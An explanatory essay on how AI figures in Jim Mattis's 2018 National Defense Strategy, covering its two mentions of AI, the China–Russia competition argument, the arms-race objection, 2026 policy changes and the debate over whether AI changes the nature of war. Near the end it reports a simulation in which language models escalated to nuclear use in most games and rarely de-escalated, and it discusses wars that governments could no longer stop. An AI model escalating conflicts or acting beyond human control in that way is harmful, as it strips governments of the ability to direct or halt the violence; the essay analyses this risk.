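# AI and great-power competition in Jim Mattis's 2018 National Defense Strategy

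## What the 2018 National Defense Strategy is and where it mentions AI

The National Defense Strategy (NDS) is the Pentagon's main statement of its priorities, and Congress requires the secretary of defense to write one. Secretary Jim Mattis released his on 19 January 2018. In it he put long-term rivalry with China and Russia, which he called great-power competition, ahead of terrorism. He also named artificial intelligence (AI) among the technologies American forces would need to win future wars.

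The full 2018 National Defense Strategy is classified. The public version is an 11-page synopsis, the Department of Defense's *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018), called "the summary" below. It uses the term "artificial intelligence" twice.

### Why the Pentagon wrote it

Before 2018, the Pentagon set out its plans in the Quadrennial Defense Review. Congress grew dissatisfied with those reviews and rewrote the requirement in December 2016, according to *The 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018), a Congressional Research Service briefing for lawmakers. Mattis's strategy was the first under the new law. It was also the first National Defense Strategy in a decade, as the Pentagon reporter Garamone (2018) noted in *DoD Official*. The department had issued the previous one without an order from Congress.

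*Secretary of Defense*, the section of the U.S. Code on the secretary's office, sets out the requirements for the strategy. One is due every fourth January, and a secretary who takes office after a presidential election must produce one as soon as possible. The secretary sends it to the heads of the armed services, the regional and functional commanders, and the defense committees of Congress. It has to state which missions come first, what threats the secretary assumes, how he will choose among them, and what major investments he plans for the following five years. Congress included "technological innovation" among those investments, so Mattis had to address technology, but the law did not require him to address AI.

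### The White House had already named AI

Each NDS must also support the president's latest National Security Strategy, which covers the economy and diplomacy as well as the armed forces. Donald Trump announced his strategy on 18 December 2017, a month before Mattis released the NDS summary.

The 2017 National Security Strategy had already mentioned AI. In its chapter on American prosperity, in a part about research and invention, the White House (2017) promised to prioritize emerging technologies that matter for growth and security, and gave eight examples: data science, encryption, autonomous technologies, gene editing, new materials, nanotechnology, advanced computing and AI. AI comes last, but it is the only one to get a follow-up sentence, on how rapidly the field is moving in everything from self-driving cars to autonomous weapons. Elsewhere in the strategy, the White House accused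 China of combining data with AI to rate its citizens' loyalty.

So people who followed the subject expected AI to appear in the defense strategy too. C4ISRNET's *Alexa, how does the US lead in military AI* (2018), a trade-press article of 4 January, predicted that it would. In the article, Paul Scharre, a technology specialist at the think tank Center for a New American Security, welcomed the prospect. His reasons went beyond weapons. He said that automation could disrupt whole economies, and that how well nations handle that disruption may help decide which of them remain leaders.

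The summary of the National Defense Strategy takes some of its vocabulary, along with its interest in technology, from the White House's National Security Strategy. Both documents call China and Russia "revisionist powers", meaning states that want to change the international order, and the summary credits the White House with the label. Both also use "overmatch", which means military superiority large enough that an opponent cannot expect to win a conventional fight. The White House described it more bluntly as having enough capability, at enough scale, that Americans never face a fair fight. A third shared term, the "National Security Innovation Base", refers to the companies, laboratories, universities and investors whose work supplies military technology. The summary does not define the last two terms, presumably because the White House had just done so.

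### Who wrote it, and how it is built

Mattis, a retired Marine Corps general, became secretary of defense on 20 January 2017 after the Senate confirmed him 98–1 (Garamone, 2017, *Mattis Takes Oath as 26th Defense Secretary*). He held the post until 31 December 2018, according to *James N. Mattis*, a page from the Department of Defense's historical office.

Elbridge Colby, then deputy assistant secretary of defense for strategy and force development, led the drafting. He had also been the Pentagon's main representative in the writing of the White House strategy, which probably accounts for some of the shared wording. *Elbridge A. Colby*, his official biography from the Department of War (the Defense Department's current name), describes both roles. It says the 2018 strategy gave priority to China's military buildup and pressed allies to carry more of the burden. It does not mention AI in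 its description of the strategy, though a biography written years later is weak evidence of what Colby cared about at the time.

The summary opens with an introduction and an account of the strategic environment. Eleven defense objectives follow, and then the longest part, on how the department means to reach them. The drafters divided that part into three "lines of effort":

- build a more lethal force
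- strengthen alliances and attract new partners
- reform the department so that it performs better and costs less

A short conclusion over Mattis's name closes the document.

### The two mentions

The first mention is on page 3, in the account of the strategic environment. The drafters are describing rapid technological change and its effect on the "character of war", or how people fight wars at a given time. They list these new technologies, in this order:

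1. advanced computing
2. "big data" analytics (searching very large bodies of data for patterns)
3. artificial intelligence
4. autonomy (a machine's ability to carry out a task without a person directing each step)
5. robotics
6. directed energy (lasers and microwave weapons, for example)
7. hypersonics (weapons that fly at more than five times the speed of sound)
8. biotechnology

The National Defense Strategy claims that these eight technologies, as a group, will ensure the United States can fight and win the wars of the future. AI is third on the list, but the order does not look like a ranking. The first five entries involve computers and machines, the next two involve the physics of weapons, and the last involves biology, so AI is probably third because it belongs next to data and autonomy. The list is also open-ended, since the strategy says the new technologies "include" these eight.

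The Pentagon's list is a more military version of the White House's eight examples. Both include computing, AI and autonomy, and the Pentagon's "big data" analytics is close to the White House's "data science." The Pentagon's list omits encryption, new materials and nanotechnology, and adds robotics, directed energy and hypersonics. AI is thus one of the few technologies that officials named first as a source of national prosperity and then, a month later, as a means of winning wars.

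The second mention is on page 7, under the first line of effort, where the strategy lists eight areas of military investment. One of them, headed "Advanced autonomous systems", is a single sentence of 26 words. It commits the department to invest broadly in military uses of autonomy, AI and machine learning (software that learns its rules from data instead of having a programmer write them), and to adopt commercial breakthroughs quickly. The heading is about autonomy, with AI as one part of it. The two overlap, but a system can be autonomous without AI, such as a naval mine that goes off with nobody directing it.

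The phrase "artificial intelligence" appears only twice in the strategy. It is absent from the eleven objectives, the pages on alliances and reform, and the conclusion. "Machine learning" occurs once, "autonomy" twice and "autonomous" once, all in the same two places as "artificial intelligence". The strategy defines none of these terms. A reader could reasonably count a promise on page 8 to bring in data scientists and computer programmers as an indirect reference, but that is a plan for the civilian workforce, and the strategy does not connect it with AI.

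AI stands out slightly because, of the eight technologies on page 3, only AI and autonomy appear again by name among the investments. Hypersonics and directed energy do not, although they are much closer to being weapons themselves.

### The launch speech

Mattis presented the summary himself at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies in Washington. His time was limited, so the transcript helps show which parts of the text he chose to emphasize.

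In *Remarks by Secretary Mattis on the National Defense Strategy*, Mattis discussed the strategy's three lines of effort. Under the first, he listed investments that would give troops what they need, naming five of the summary's eight investment areas: space and cyberspace, nuclear deterrent forces, missile defense, advanced autonomous systems, and logistics. The summary includes AI under advanced autonomous systems, but Mattis gave only that heading and did not return to the subject. He never said "artificial intelligence" in the speech or the discussion afterwards.

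A student then read out eight questions from the audience:

- whether capability or size matters more in the near term
- how the strategy would modernize the force for a conflict with rising powers
- how it ties in with the State Department and other civilian agencies
- how to get allies to build up their own defenses
- how to keep the lessons of counterinsurgency
- cybersecurity
- a possible government shutdown
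- deterrence in space

None of the questions the student read was about AI. The second gave Mattis a chance to mention it, but he instead described a process of looking at what other countries can do and what technology is bringing, setting priorities by the threat, and then allocating money. On cybersecurity, he praised the Silicon Valley people on the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, but again did not mention AI. Someone in the audience may still have submitted a question about AI, because Mattis remarked that there had been more questions than the student read.

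Congress was on the verge of letting the government shut down that morning, and Mattis devoted much of his effort to the issue of funding. He argued that spending caps and stopgap budgets had harmed the readiness of his forces more than any enemy in the field.

Colby's briefing to reporters shortly before the speech left a similar impression. By Garamone's account, Colby spoke of new technologies in general terms, while Pentagon officials mentioned advanced autonomous systems at the end of a remark about missile defense. Early readers did not read the document as an AI strategy either. The Congressional Research Service summarized the item on page 7 as "autonomous and unmanned systems", omitting AI. Brookings' *How to read the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018), a commentary from the week after the launch, has nothing on AI; its examples of where the money would go are nuclear forces,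 space, cyber and missile defense.

### How much a short public summary can show

By Brookings's count, the summary is about 80 percent shorter than the last Quadrennial Defense Review, from 2014, and Mattis's team largely resisted letting every office add its pet issue. With space so limited, it seems reasonable to infer from the place of AI and autonomy among the eight investment areas that they had support at the top of the department.

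Word counts are a poor guide to AI's priority in the strategy. The item on missile defense is 21 words long, five fewer than the one that includes AI, but this does not show that AI ranked higher, because the Pentagon was working on an entire review of missile defense. Similarly, AI's two mentions in 11 pages do not show that it was an afterthought, because most of the other technologies on the list got only one.

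Secrecy is the bigger obstacle. Mattis explained that parts of the strategy are classified because the department owes some confidentiality to the troops who will carry it out. The contents of the public summary therefore depend on what is safe to print as well as on what is important, and a reader cannot separate the two. By law, the classified version must include the major investments of the next five years. It may well describe AI programs in detail, but it is also possible that it contains little about AI beyond the one public sentence.

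The public summary gives no funding figure for AI and names no AI program. It does not specify which military tasks machines should take over or how closely people should supervise them. Mattis told his audience that a strategy without resources is "nothing more than a hallucination". The summary, as Brookings pointed out, contains little about where the department would stop spending, and a full account of the trade-offs had to wait for the budget request a few weeks later.

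When Mattis wrote the strategy, the law required a classified version with an unclassified summary, which is why the public record is so thin. The *2019 US Code* (2019) still contained that wording. In December 2022, Congress changed the law to require the secretary of defense to deliver both a classified and an unclassified version, and the unclassified version may not be a summary.

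## Competition with China and Russia as the reason for military AI

Mattis's case for military AI is part of a broader case for new military technology. His drafters never set it out in one place, but the pieces are all in the summary, and they fit together in four steps:

1. Rivalry with other states has replaced terrorism as the main concern of US national security.
2. American forces no longer have an uncontested advantage in any domain.
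3. Many new technologies come from commercial companies, so rivals will get them too, and American overmatch will shrink.
4. The United States must therefore put new technology to military use faster and better than its rivals do.

AI comes in only at the third step, as one of eight technologies.

### Rivalry ahead of terrorism

The 2018 National Defense Strategy ranks rivalry between states above terrorism because China and Russia pose large threats now and those threats could grow.

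Putting competition with China and Russia first was a choice of priorities, and it was less new than the launch suggested. The Congressional Research Service, in its briefing on the strategy, counted the same five threats that earlier administrations had listed: China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and terrorist groups with global reach. Mattis changed the ranking. Cancian and Park (2026) describe a precedent for that too in *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, an analysis for the think tank CSIS. In 2014 the Obama administration still saw Russia and China as possible partners as well as threats. After Russia occupied Crimea, the administration adopted a list that put Russia first, China second and terrorism last. Two administrations from opposing parties reached much the same view, which makes this the least controversial step in the argument.

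The ranking matters for AI because American forces were already far better equipped than any terrorist group, so a shrinking technological lead is much more dangerous against a state with a modern military. The Pentagon also had reasons besides rivalry to develop AI. Its most prominent AI project at the time, Project Maven, analyzed drone video for the campaign against the Islamic State.

### An eroding advantage

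The 2018 National Defense Strategy says that for decades American forces could generally deploy when they wanted, assemble where they wanted and operate how they wanted. It says that air, land, sea, space and cyberspace are now all "contested."

"Contested" is much weaker than "lost". The public summary of the National Defense Strategy contains no figures showing how far the erosion has gone, though the classified version may.

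The 2018 National Defense Strategy gives several causes for the erosion of the US military advantage. Rivals have modernized, but the United States has also been through its longest continuous stretch of armed conflict, and the Pentagon has put off training, maintenance and purchases for a decade and a half. AI does little for worn-out units or late budgets, so the erosion is a reason to buy AI only to the extent that rivals' technology caused it.

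Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, thought rivals' technology was eroding the American military advantage. In March 2018 he was co-chairing a new task force on AI at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. At the launch briefing, recorded in CNAS's *Transcript* (2018), he said that China had concluded in 1996 that it could not match American conventional forces and would have to offset them with a few chosen technologies. He listed hypersonics, directed energy, electromagnetic railguns, and AI and autonomy. He thought the United States was finding out "what it feels like to be offset". Work cited no documents for this, so it is best taken as an experienced official's reading of Chinese behavior. But his account gives a reason to think that AI in particular is part of the problem, which the strategy's summary does not give.

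### Commercial technology and overmatch

The 2018 National Defense Strategy argues that because many technological advances will come from the commercial sector, "state competitors and non-state actors will also have access to them", which puts American overmatch at risk. This is the part of its argument most directly relevant to AI.

By contrast, the Cold War guided weapons and battle networks of the 1970s and 1980s generally came out of government laboratories, as Work pointed out. A government can keep its own laboratory's results secret for years, but it has far less control over a product that a company sells to the public.

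AI fits this description well. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (April 2018) put American technology companies' investment in AI at $20–30 billion in 2016. That was more than 30 times the Pentagon's unclassified AI spending that fiscal year, which was just over $600 million. Researchers also publish much of what they find. Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur on the CNAS task force, said that a person could read new AI papers all day and never catch up. Robert Work expected a world of "fast leaders and fast followers" and doubted that the United States could ever build a two-decade lead.

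Husain gave an example of what can happen when a government tries to hold technology back. After the September 2001 attacks, about half a dozen friendly states asked to buy American Predator drones, and Washington mostly refused. All of them now have drones, he said, and all the drones are Chinese. China also gets the data from their use, which helps it build better ones.

The strategy makes the spread of AI sound more even than it was, though. Chips and experienced people are harder to get from other countries than papers and code. According to the Congressional Research Service, American companies made the more capable versions of the graphics chips that run AI software, and in September 2017 Trump blocked a Chinese firm from buying the American chipmaker Lattice Semiconductor. Half of American data scientists had more than ten years' experience, while half of China's had less than five.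 Many commercial AI products also needed significant changes before a military could use them.

Access to AI does not by itself give a rival a military capability, and a country could stay ahead for some time even if everyone reads the same papers. The 2018 National Defense Strategy partly accepts this. The same paragraph calls for better protection of the National Security Innovation Base, which makes sense only if there is still something to protect.

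### Faster adoption as the answer

If everyone can get the same technology, a military's advantage depends on how well it uses that technology. The 2018 National Defense Strategy makes this point on page 10, saying that success now goes to the country that "better integrates" a new technology and adapts its way of fighting, not to the one that develops it first.

That seems right, but it also limits what the United States can hope for, because a lead that depends on quick adoption lasts only until the other side catches up. The Congressional Research Service reported that Chinese work on military AI ran so closely parallel to American work that some Pentagon leaders were worried about their chances of gaining a unique and lasting advantage. Faster adoption might therefore stop China from pulling ahead without restoring overmatch. The National Defense Strategy does not discuss this possibility.

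Some experts cited in the same report expected China to end up with less safe military AI because it wanted to be first. They thought a more careful American pace could produce more capable systems in the long run. Jason Matheny, who ran the intelligence agencies' research arm, said China's centralized push could lead to a big success or a big failure.

### The missing link to China and Russia

A reader might expect the pages on China and Russia to describe their AI programs. They contain nothing on the subject.

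The 2018 National Defense Strategy accuses China of using military modernization, influence operations and predatory economics to coerce its neighbors, and of militarizing features in the South China Sea. It expects China to seek dominance in the Indo-Pacific first and to displace the United States globally later. It accuses Russia of violating its neighbors' borders, trying to break up NATO and expanding its nuclear arsenal. The strategy comes closest to linking either country to AI when it says Russia has used "emerging technologies" to subvert democratic processes in Georgia, Crimea and eastern Ukraine, which presumably refers to online propaganda and hacking. The passage on commercial technology mentions "state competitors" without naming any. The strategy does not claim that China or Russia leads in AI, or even that either is trying to.

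The Congressional Research Service opened its April 2018 report with public evidence linking military AI to competition with China and Russia. On 20 July 2017, the Chinese government published a plan to take the lead in AI by 2030. The plan called AI a "strategic technology" and a focus of international competition, and the report put the planned government funding at more than $150 billion. Less than two months later, Vladimir Putin said that whoever becomes the leader in AI "will rule the world".

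The rest of that report makes a much stronger case about China than about Russia. Chinese teams won the top prize in a leading image-recognition contest in 2016 and 2017. A Chinese university with military ties flew a swarm of 1,000 drones at an air show. In 2017, Beijing also created a commission to speed the transfer of AI from companies and research institutions to the military. Some analysts, however, described the funding system as inefficient and often corrupt, and Chinese AI papers ranked 34th in the world for quality, although they outnumbered American ones.

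On the evidence of 2018, the competition argument for military AI was mostly about China. Russia had set a goal of making 30 percent of its military equipment robotic by 2025, and it had tested an unmanned ground vehicle that can carry a machine gun. But its defense budget fell by 7 percent in 2017, with more cuts to come, and its startups' AI tools were generally worse than American and Chinese ones. Some analysts countered that Russia had caused plenty of disruption online without ever leading in internet technology.

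### Work and Mattis name China

At the CNAS briefing, Work called China "the pacing competitor in A.I.", meaning the rival whose progress sets the speed the United States has to match. He was thinking first of the economy, because he thought national security depended on it. He also said the task force would not treat the competition as an AI arms race.

Work rejected the label "arms race" but kept much of the urgency that goes with it. He preferred a comparison with the Space Race and wanted a national AI agency modeled on NASA. The Space Race was also a Cold War contest, but Work was mainly interested in how it had mobilized Congress and drawn a generation of young people into science and engineering.

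A reporter asked Work whether the head of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, was right that the United States was still ahead of China. Work said he would never approach a competition that way and preferred to assume that the two countries were even. Assuming this may motivate people, but it is a poor way to weigh evidence, because no finding about China's progress could justify slowing down.

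In a May 2018 memo to Trump, Mattis warned that the United States was not keeping pace with China on AI and asked for a presidential commission. The New York Times reported the memo that August. It is the clearest sign that Mattis himself connected AI with China, a connection that readers of the summary have to make for themselves. His request for a commission suggests that he thought the problem was too big for his own department. Work had made the same argument in November 2017, when he told an interviewer that "this is not something the Pentagon can fix by itself".

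### The arms-race objection

If the United States speeds up its military AI in response to China, China may speed up its own. Both countries would then spend more without becoming safer.

Some evidence suggests that this was already happening, and that Beijing had its own version of Mattis's argument, with the United States as the rival. The Congressional Research Service found that China's military AI was largely shaped by observation of American defense plans and by fear that a "generational gap" between the two militaries was widening.

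On 17 February 2018, as Mattis flew home from a security conference in Munich, a reporter asked him why he had made the competition with Russia and China so much more explicit, and how he had weighed the risks of an arms race. In the Department of Defense's *Press Gaggle by Secretary Mattis En Route to Washington, D.C.*, Mattis answers only the first part. He said that China had made the competition explicit by building military outposts in the South China Sea, that Russia had done so by taking Crimea, backing separatists in eastern Ukraine and meddling in elections, and that "all we did was account for it in writing."

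Mattis did not address the risk. It would be unfair to conclude much from his answer to one two-part question on a plane, especially since he took a harder question about AI and the nature of war in the same session. But the answer does show that he assumed the competition already existed and that describing it changed nothing.

Some researchers disputed that point. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race carries its own risks, in addition to those of an actual race, because it can encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance and can make conflict more likely. They wanted governments and researchers to describe AI in ways that encourage collaboration. Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding made a related argument against zero-sum thinking about the United States and China in *Beyond the AI Arms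 Race* (2018), an essay for *Foreign Affairs*. Both pieces had a wider target than Mattis's strategy, whose drafters never used the phrase "arms race".

Mattis's defenders could point to page 2 of the 2018 National Defense Strategy, which describes its "most far-reaching objective" as putting military relations with China "on a path of transparency and non-aggression". Achieving this would make an arms race less likely.

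The strategy does little to support this aim, however. It proposes no talks, inspections or limits on weapons, omits the aim from its list of eleven defense objectives, and sets no similar aim for Russia. It also says on page 5 that American operations should be unpredictable to adversaries, which is hard to combine with transparency. The first Trump administration did not follow the aim in practice either. It pushed to limit contacts between the two militaries because it doubted that many of them benefited the United States, as Lin and Hart (2026) recall in *What Does the Trump Administration's New National Defense Strategy Say About China?*, also for CSIS.

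Deterrence is a better reply. The National Defense Strategy holds that rivals will give up aggression only if they see that the United States is strong, so a country that held back to avoid a race might invite the war it feared. How serious the objection is depends largely on whether China would have slowed down if the United States had. China feared a widening gap, which suggests that it was reacting to American plans, but it also aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, which suggests that it would have pressed on regardless. Both are probably true to some degree, so the risk of fueling a race is a real drawback of Mattis's approach, though it does not show that the approach was wrong.

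### The framing in 2025 and 2026

Trump's second administration has largely dropped the language of great-power competition. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), published late that year, criticized earlier elites for seeking permanent American domination of the world. It still called for the United States to have the most technologically advanced military. According to the trade outlet MeriTalk, it also called for more research on military uses of AI, quantum computing and autonomous systems.

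The Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026) followed on 23 January. Its wording differs from the 2018 summary on every point that matters here:

| | 2018 summary | 2026 strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Top priority | Long-term competition with China and Russia | Defense of the US homeland |
| China | A "strategic competitor" and revisionist power | The world's second most powerful country, to deter "through strength, not confrontation" |
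| Russia | A principal priority alongside China | A "persistent but manageable threat" to NATO's eastern members |
| AI | One of eight technologies for winning wars, and part of an investment area | One mention, as a technology to adopt in rebuilding the defense industry |

The department now says it does not want to dominate, strangle or humiliate China, and it proposes a wider range of contacts between the two militaries. Colby, who led the drafting in 2018 and is now the Pentagon's top policy official, has spoken of ending "needless confrontation". Lin and Hart warn against reading this as a loss of interest in the Chinese threat. Despite the softer tone, the department still plans a strong defense along the First Island Chain, the line of islands off China's coast, which would cover most of the likely flashpoints, including Taiwan.

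The 2026 strategy no longer presents great-power rivalry as the reason for military AI. Much of the material on technology has moved to the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), released in August, which lists twelve technologies for maintaining American "dominance" in key military domains. The list includes "AI and autonomy" and, again, directed energy and hypersonics. Breaking Defense's *New White House strategy clarifies military tech priorities* (2026) describes a separate section on future breakthroughs that could upset the strategic balance and surprise the United States, with artificial general intelligence as one of three examples. The government has therefore dropped the word "dominate" for its aims toward China but kept it for technology.

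The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails on the technology (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Days later, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they announced a continuing "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred name for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) also include a promise of a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

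This is closer to "transparency" than anything Mattis's drafters proposed, and it concerns a subject they never connected with China. It has not ended the competition, and analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) expected the competition to continue despite the shared risk.

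## Whether AI changes the character of war or its nature

The 2018 National Defense Strategy predicts that new technology will change the character of war. A month after its release, Mattis wondered aloud whether AI might also change the nature of war, which American officers traditionally regard as permanent.

### Clausewitz's distinction

The distinction goes back to Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general of the Napoleonic era. In *On War*, he defined war as an act of violence meant to make an opponent do our will. He also called it a continuation of policy by other means, meaning that governments fight for a purpose, which should guide how they fight.

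Clausewitz compared war to a chameleon because it changes somewhat in each case. He also saw three tendencies that are always present in varying strength. He linked violence and hatred mainly to the people, chance to the general and the army, and political purpose to the government. Writers on strategy call these his "trinity".

In *Will War's Nature Change in the Seventh Military Revolution?* (winter 2017–18), Frank Hoffman, a retired Marine officer at the National Defense University, defines the nature of war as what war is and its character as how people fight it. War is by nature a violent, political contest between opposing wills.

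Gunpowder changed the character of war but not its nature. In time, it made armored knights and high castle walls obsolete, but armies with guns still used violence to impose their political will on an enemy who fought back. Clausewitz cited gunpowder and the steady improvement of firearms as proof that civilization had not weakened the drive to destroy the enemy.

Some writers treat war's nature as permanent by definition. The strategist Colin Gray, quoted in Modern Diplomacy's *How Emerging Technologies Are Redefining the Future of Warfare* (2025), held that if the nature of war changed, the result would no longer be war. On that view, AI might replace war with something else, but it could not change war's nature. Other writers use "nature" to mean the balance among Clausewitz's three tendencies, which can shift. Much of the disagreement about AI comes from this difference in meaning.

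### The sentence in the strategy

The Department of Defense's Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy says on page 3 that "new commercial technology will change society and, ultimately, the character of war." That sentence does not name AI, but the one before it lists AI among eight new technologies. Applying the claim to AI is a safe inference, since much of AI comes from companies and it fits the word "commercial" far better than hypersonics or directed energy does.

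The prediction is also modest. It gives no date beyond "ultimately", and the National Defense Strategy does not explain how a change in society would change war. Slightly earlier, the strategy describes a battlefield that is becoming deadlier, faster and wider in reach. These changes are presumably part of what the prediction refers to, but the strategy does not connect them with AI.

The 2018 National Defense Strategy makes no claim about the nature of war, in keeping with the conventional position at the Pentagon. In a January 2017 interview with Joint Force Quarterly, Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, described a study of how technology was affecting "the character, but not the nature, of war".

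Within months Work had changed his mind. Breaking Defense's *War Without Fear* (2017) reports that he told an AI conference he now believed AI would change the nature of war too. He joked that he had waited to say so until his boss, Mattis, was out of the country. He argued that fear is part of the nature of war, and that it was unclear how fear would work when much of the action is between unmanned systems.

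Mattis had firmly believed in the traditional view. Lydia Kostopoulos's 2018 Small Wars Journal article, *War is Having an Identity Crisis*, quotes emails he sent in 2003–04 to officers about to return to Iraq. He told them that the nature of war had not fundamentally changed and that Alexander the Great would not have been perplexed by the enemy there.

### What Mattis told reporters

On 17 February 2018, on the flight home from Munich, the reporter who had just asked Mattis about an arms race asked him whether AI might make war less human. The Department of Defense transcript is rough in places, but Mattis's reasoning is clear, and AFP's *Artificial intelligence poses questions for nature of war* (2018) records the same doubts in slightly different words.

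Mattis began by comparing the nature of war to H2O, presumably because water is the same substance whether it is ice or steam. He listed its ingredients as equipment, technology, courage, competence, integration of capabilities, fear and cowardice, which together make war unpredictable. Technology is an odd item on that list, since followers of Clausewitz usually say it shapes war's character. If it is an ingredient of war's nature, it is no surprise that a new technology might change that nature.

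Mattis then said that the character of war changes all the time. He compared war to a chameleon, an image he credited to "an old dead German," and said that it adapts to its time, technology and terrain.

Mattis described AI as machines that learn and adapt quickly and are "somewhat just released". He contrasted this with the unmanned aerial vehicle, which he considered one of the most misnamed weapons in the American arsenal. Nobody sits in the cockpit, but someone flies it, another person looks over the pilot's shoulder, others receive its data, and others decide whether it carries bombs or cameras. He thought a drone probably takes more people to fly than a manned airplane.

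Mattis said AI is "fundamentally different". He did not know whether it would remove part of the nature of war, because at some point a human would still do something, even if only to open the garage door and let the machines out.

Mattis said that if war ever ran "completely on automatic pilot" and everyone became a spectator, it would no longer serve a political purpose. He described conflict as a social problem that needs human solutions.

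Mattis was "certainly questioning" his "original premise that the fundamental nature of war will not change", but he did not have the answers yet. He was looking to the Defense Innovation Board, whose members had been thinking about AI for 20 years, for help that people with a "legacy mindset" like his own could not give.

Aaron Mehta, who reported the exchange for C4ISRNET, thought Mattis and his successors would have to face the fact that war might stop resembling what it has been throughout human history. He also pointed out that the Pentagon was then working on AI to help pilots and operators make better decisions, which is far short of a war on automatic pilot.

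### The argument in steps

Mattis was thinking aloud, but his answer can be set out as an argument:

1. War is by nature a human activity that serves a political purpose.
2. Earlier weapons, including drones, did not change this, because people still directed them.
3. AI may allow machines to fight without people directing them.
4. If machines did everything and people only watched, war would serve no political purpose.
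5. AI might therefore change the nature of war.

A government could start a fully automatic war to seize a province, and it would still want the province after machines took over the fighting. The claim that such a war would serve no political purpose is therefore the weakest step in the argument.

Clausewitz wrote that if war broke free of policy as soon as it began, it would be like a mine, which nobody can steer once it explodes. He rejected that picture because real wars last long enough for leaders to influence them. He thought policy must keep influencing the fighting as far as the forces it has released allow, so by his standard a political decision to open the garage door is not enough.

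### A piloted drone

A piloted drone does not change the nature of war, for the reasons Mattis gave. People decide what it carries, where it flies and what it attacks.

A possible objection is that drone pilots face almost no danger. In *L'Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?* (2026), Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a researcher at the French think tank Ifri, discusses the view that soldiers are permitted to kill because they risk death themselves. Drones weaken that justification, but so did artillery and bombers before them. If distance alone could change war's nature, it would have done so long ago, since, as she notes, weapons have been moving fighters away from their targets since the sling and the bow.

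### A weapon that selects targets within set limits

In his 2017 talk, Work described a weapon that people would launch with a list of five permitted targets, ranked by priority. If it found none of them, it would dive into the ocean or destroy itself rather than select another target.

Here people have made the important choice in advance, so the political purpose remains, but they have less control over the fighting. Hoffman (2018), in *Winter Isn't Coming, but HAL's Grandkids Are*, gives the example of a ship under attack by a swarm. An operator nominally supervises the defenses but cannot react in time, so the crew's lives depend on an algorithm. Senior leaders still start the war, set its aims and choose where to fight.

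Human limits can also be weaker in practice than on paper. De Roucy-Rochegonde describes the American-Israeli campaign against Iran in February and March 2026, in which the AI-enabled Maven Smart System helped the attackers strike more than 900 targets in twelve hours. On the first day, bombs hit a primary school in Minab and killed 168 people, most of them schoolgirls. Amnesty International blamed outdated intelligence, which no AI program had flagged.

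De Roucy-Rochegonde argues that people who must check a machine's recommendations very quickly keep little more than a veto. Minab is good evidence that human judgment can fail in such a system, but it is not evidence that the war had lost its political purpose, because governments had chosen to fight it.

### A war run by machines on both sides

Kostopoulos writes that if autonomous systems only fight each other, the result is "no longer war" but an expensive cockfight. In her view, states might as well settle their disputes in a virtual contest, which would cost less and destroy nothing. She dates Mattis's remark to February 2017, a year too early.

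Clausewitz thought it a fallacy that civilized states could someday do without armies and compare their strengths in "a kind of algebraic action", because war also involves passion. A government that lost a virtual contest would have little reason to give up a province unless the winner could take it by force. Robot armies would not remove that force, because the side whose machines lost would still have cities and people that the other side's machines could attack.

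AI would change the nature of war, and not only its character, if governments could no longer stop the fighting. If two governments send out autonomous forces but can still recall them and make peace when one has had enough, they are fighting a war in Clausewitz's sense, though with very few soldiers. If neither can recall its forces, they cannot bargain or cut their losses. The war is then like a mine that nobody can control once it is set off, which Clausewitz said real war was not. Mattis's remark about spectators is too strong because it holds only for wars that governments cannot stop.

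Machines might also start fighting for no human purpose. Ares Compagnoni (2023), in *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, says this would be "an unnatural disaster" rather than war.

De Roucy-Rochegonde thinks speed alone could take control away from governments. In 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev had days to exchange letters and back down, but leaders of two AI-equipped powers might have minutes or seconds. The side that paused to consult a human would be at a disadvantage. No war has tested this, because in the recent ones she discusses, the opponents were not equally equipped with AI.

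She cites an experiment by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who put three leading language models through 21 simulated nuclear crises. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of the games, and the models tried to de-escalate after an enemy strike only 18 percent of the time. These results are alarming, but a simulation cannot show how much authority a real government would give AI.

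### Change by degrees

Hoffman, writing before Mattis's remarks, expected AI to change the nature of war by degrees. He went through Clausewitz's three tendencies in turn:

- **Political direction** could weaken, because very fast attacks would force governments to delegate their responses in advance.
- **Popular passion** could fade if robots did the fighting, which would make wars easier to start and to prolong. Governments could also use automated propaganda to inflame an enemy's population.
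- **Chance** would remain. Machines do not tire or panic, but they break down, learn the wrong lessons and interact with other machines in ways nobody predicted.

Hoffman still thought politically directed violence would endure as long as people direct wars, write the code and maintain the machines. His view seems more useful than a yes-or-no answer, because it allows that political control could seriously weaken well before war becomes fully automatic.

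He also found support in Clausewitz's German. In a standard English translation, the chameleon adapts its "characteristics", but the original word is *Natur*, meaning that war alters its nature somewhat in each case. So the image Mattis used to explain war's character was originally about its nature. In *The tenth man*, a response to Mattis's change of heart, Peter Layton noted the irony that both sides of the debate quote Clausewitz.

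Hoffman went further in *Squaring Clausewitz's Trinity in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* (2019), suggesting that decades from now, machine reasoning might count as a new element of war.

### Replies in 2025 and 2026

Many people still defend the traditional view. Kumiharu Shigehara, in The Japan Times, argues that AI may change the instruments of war but does not remove its political nature, because no algorithm can decide what a nation's war aims should be. His argument is a good answer to the idea that AI has already made war unpolitical, but it is less useful for understanding a war whose aims people chose and whose course they cannot control.

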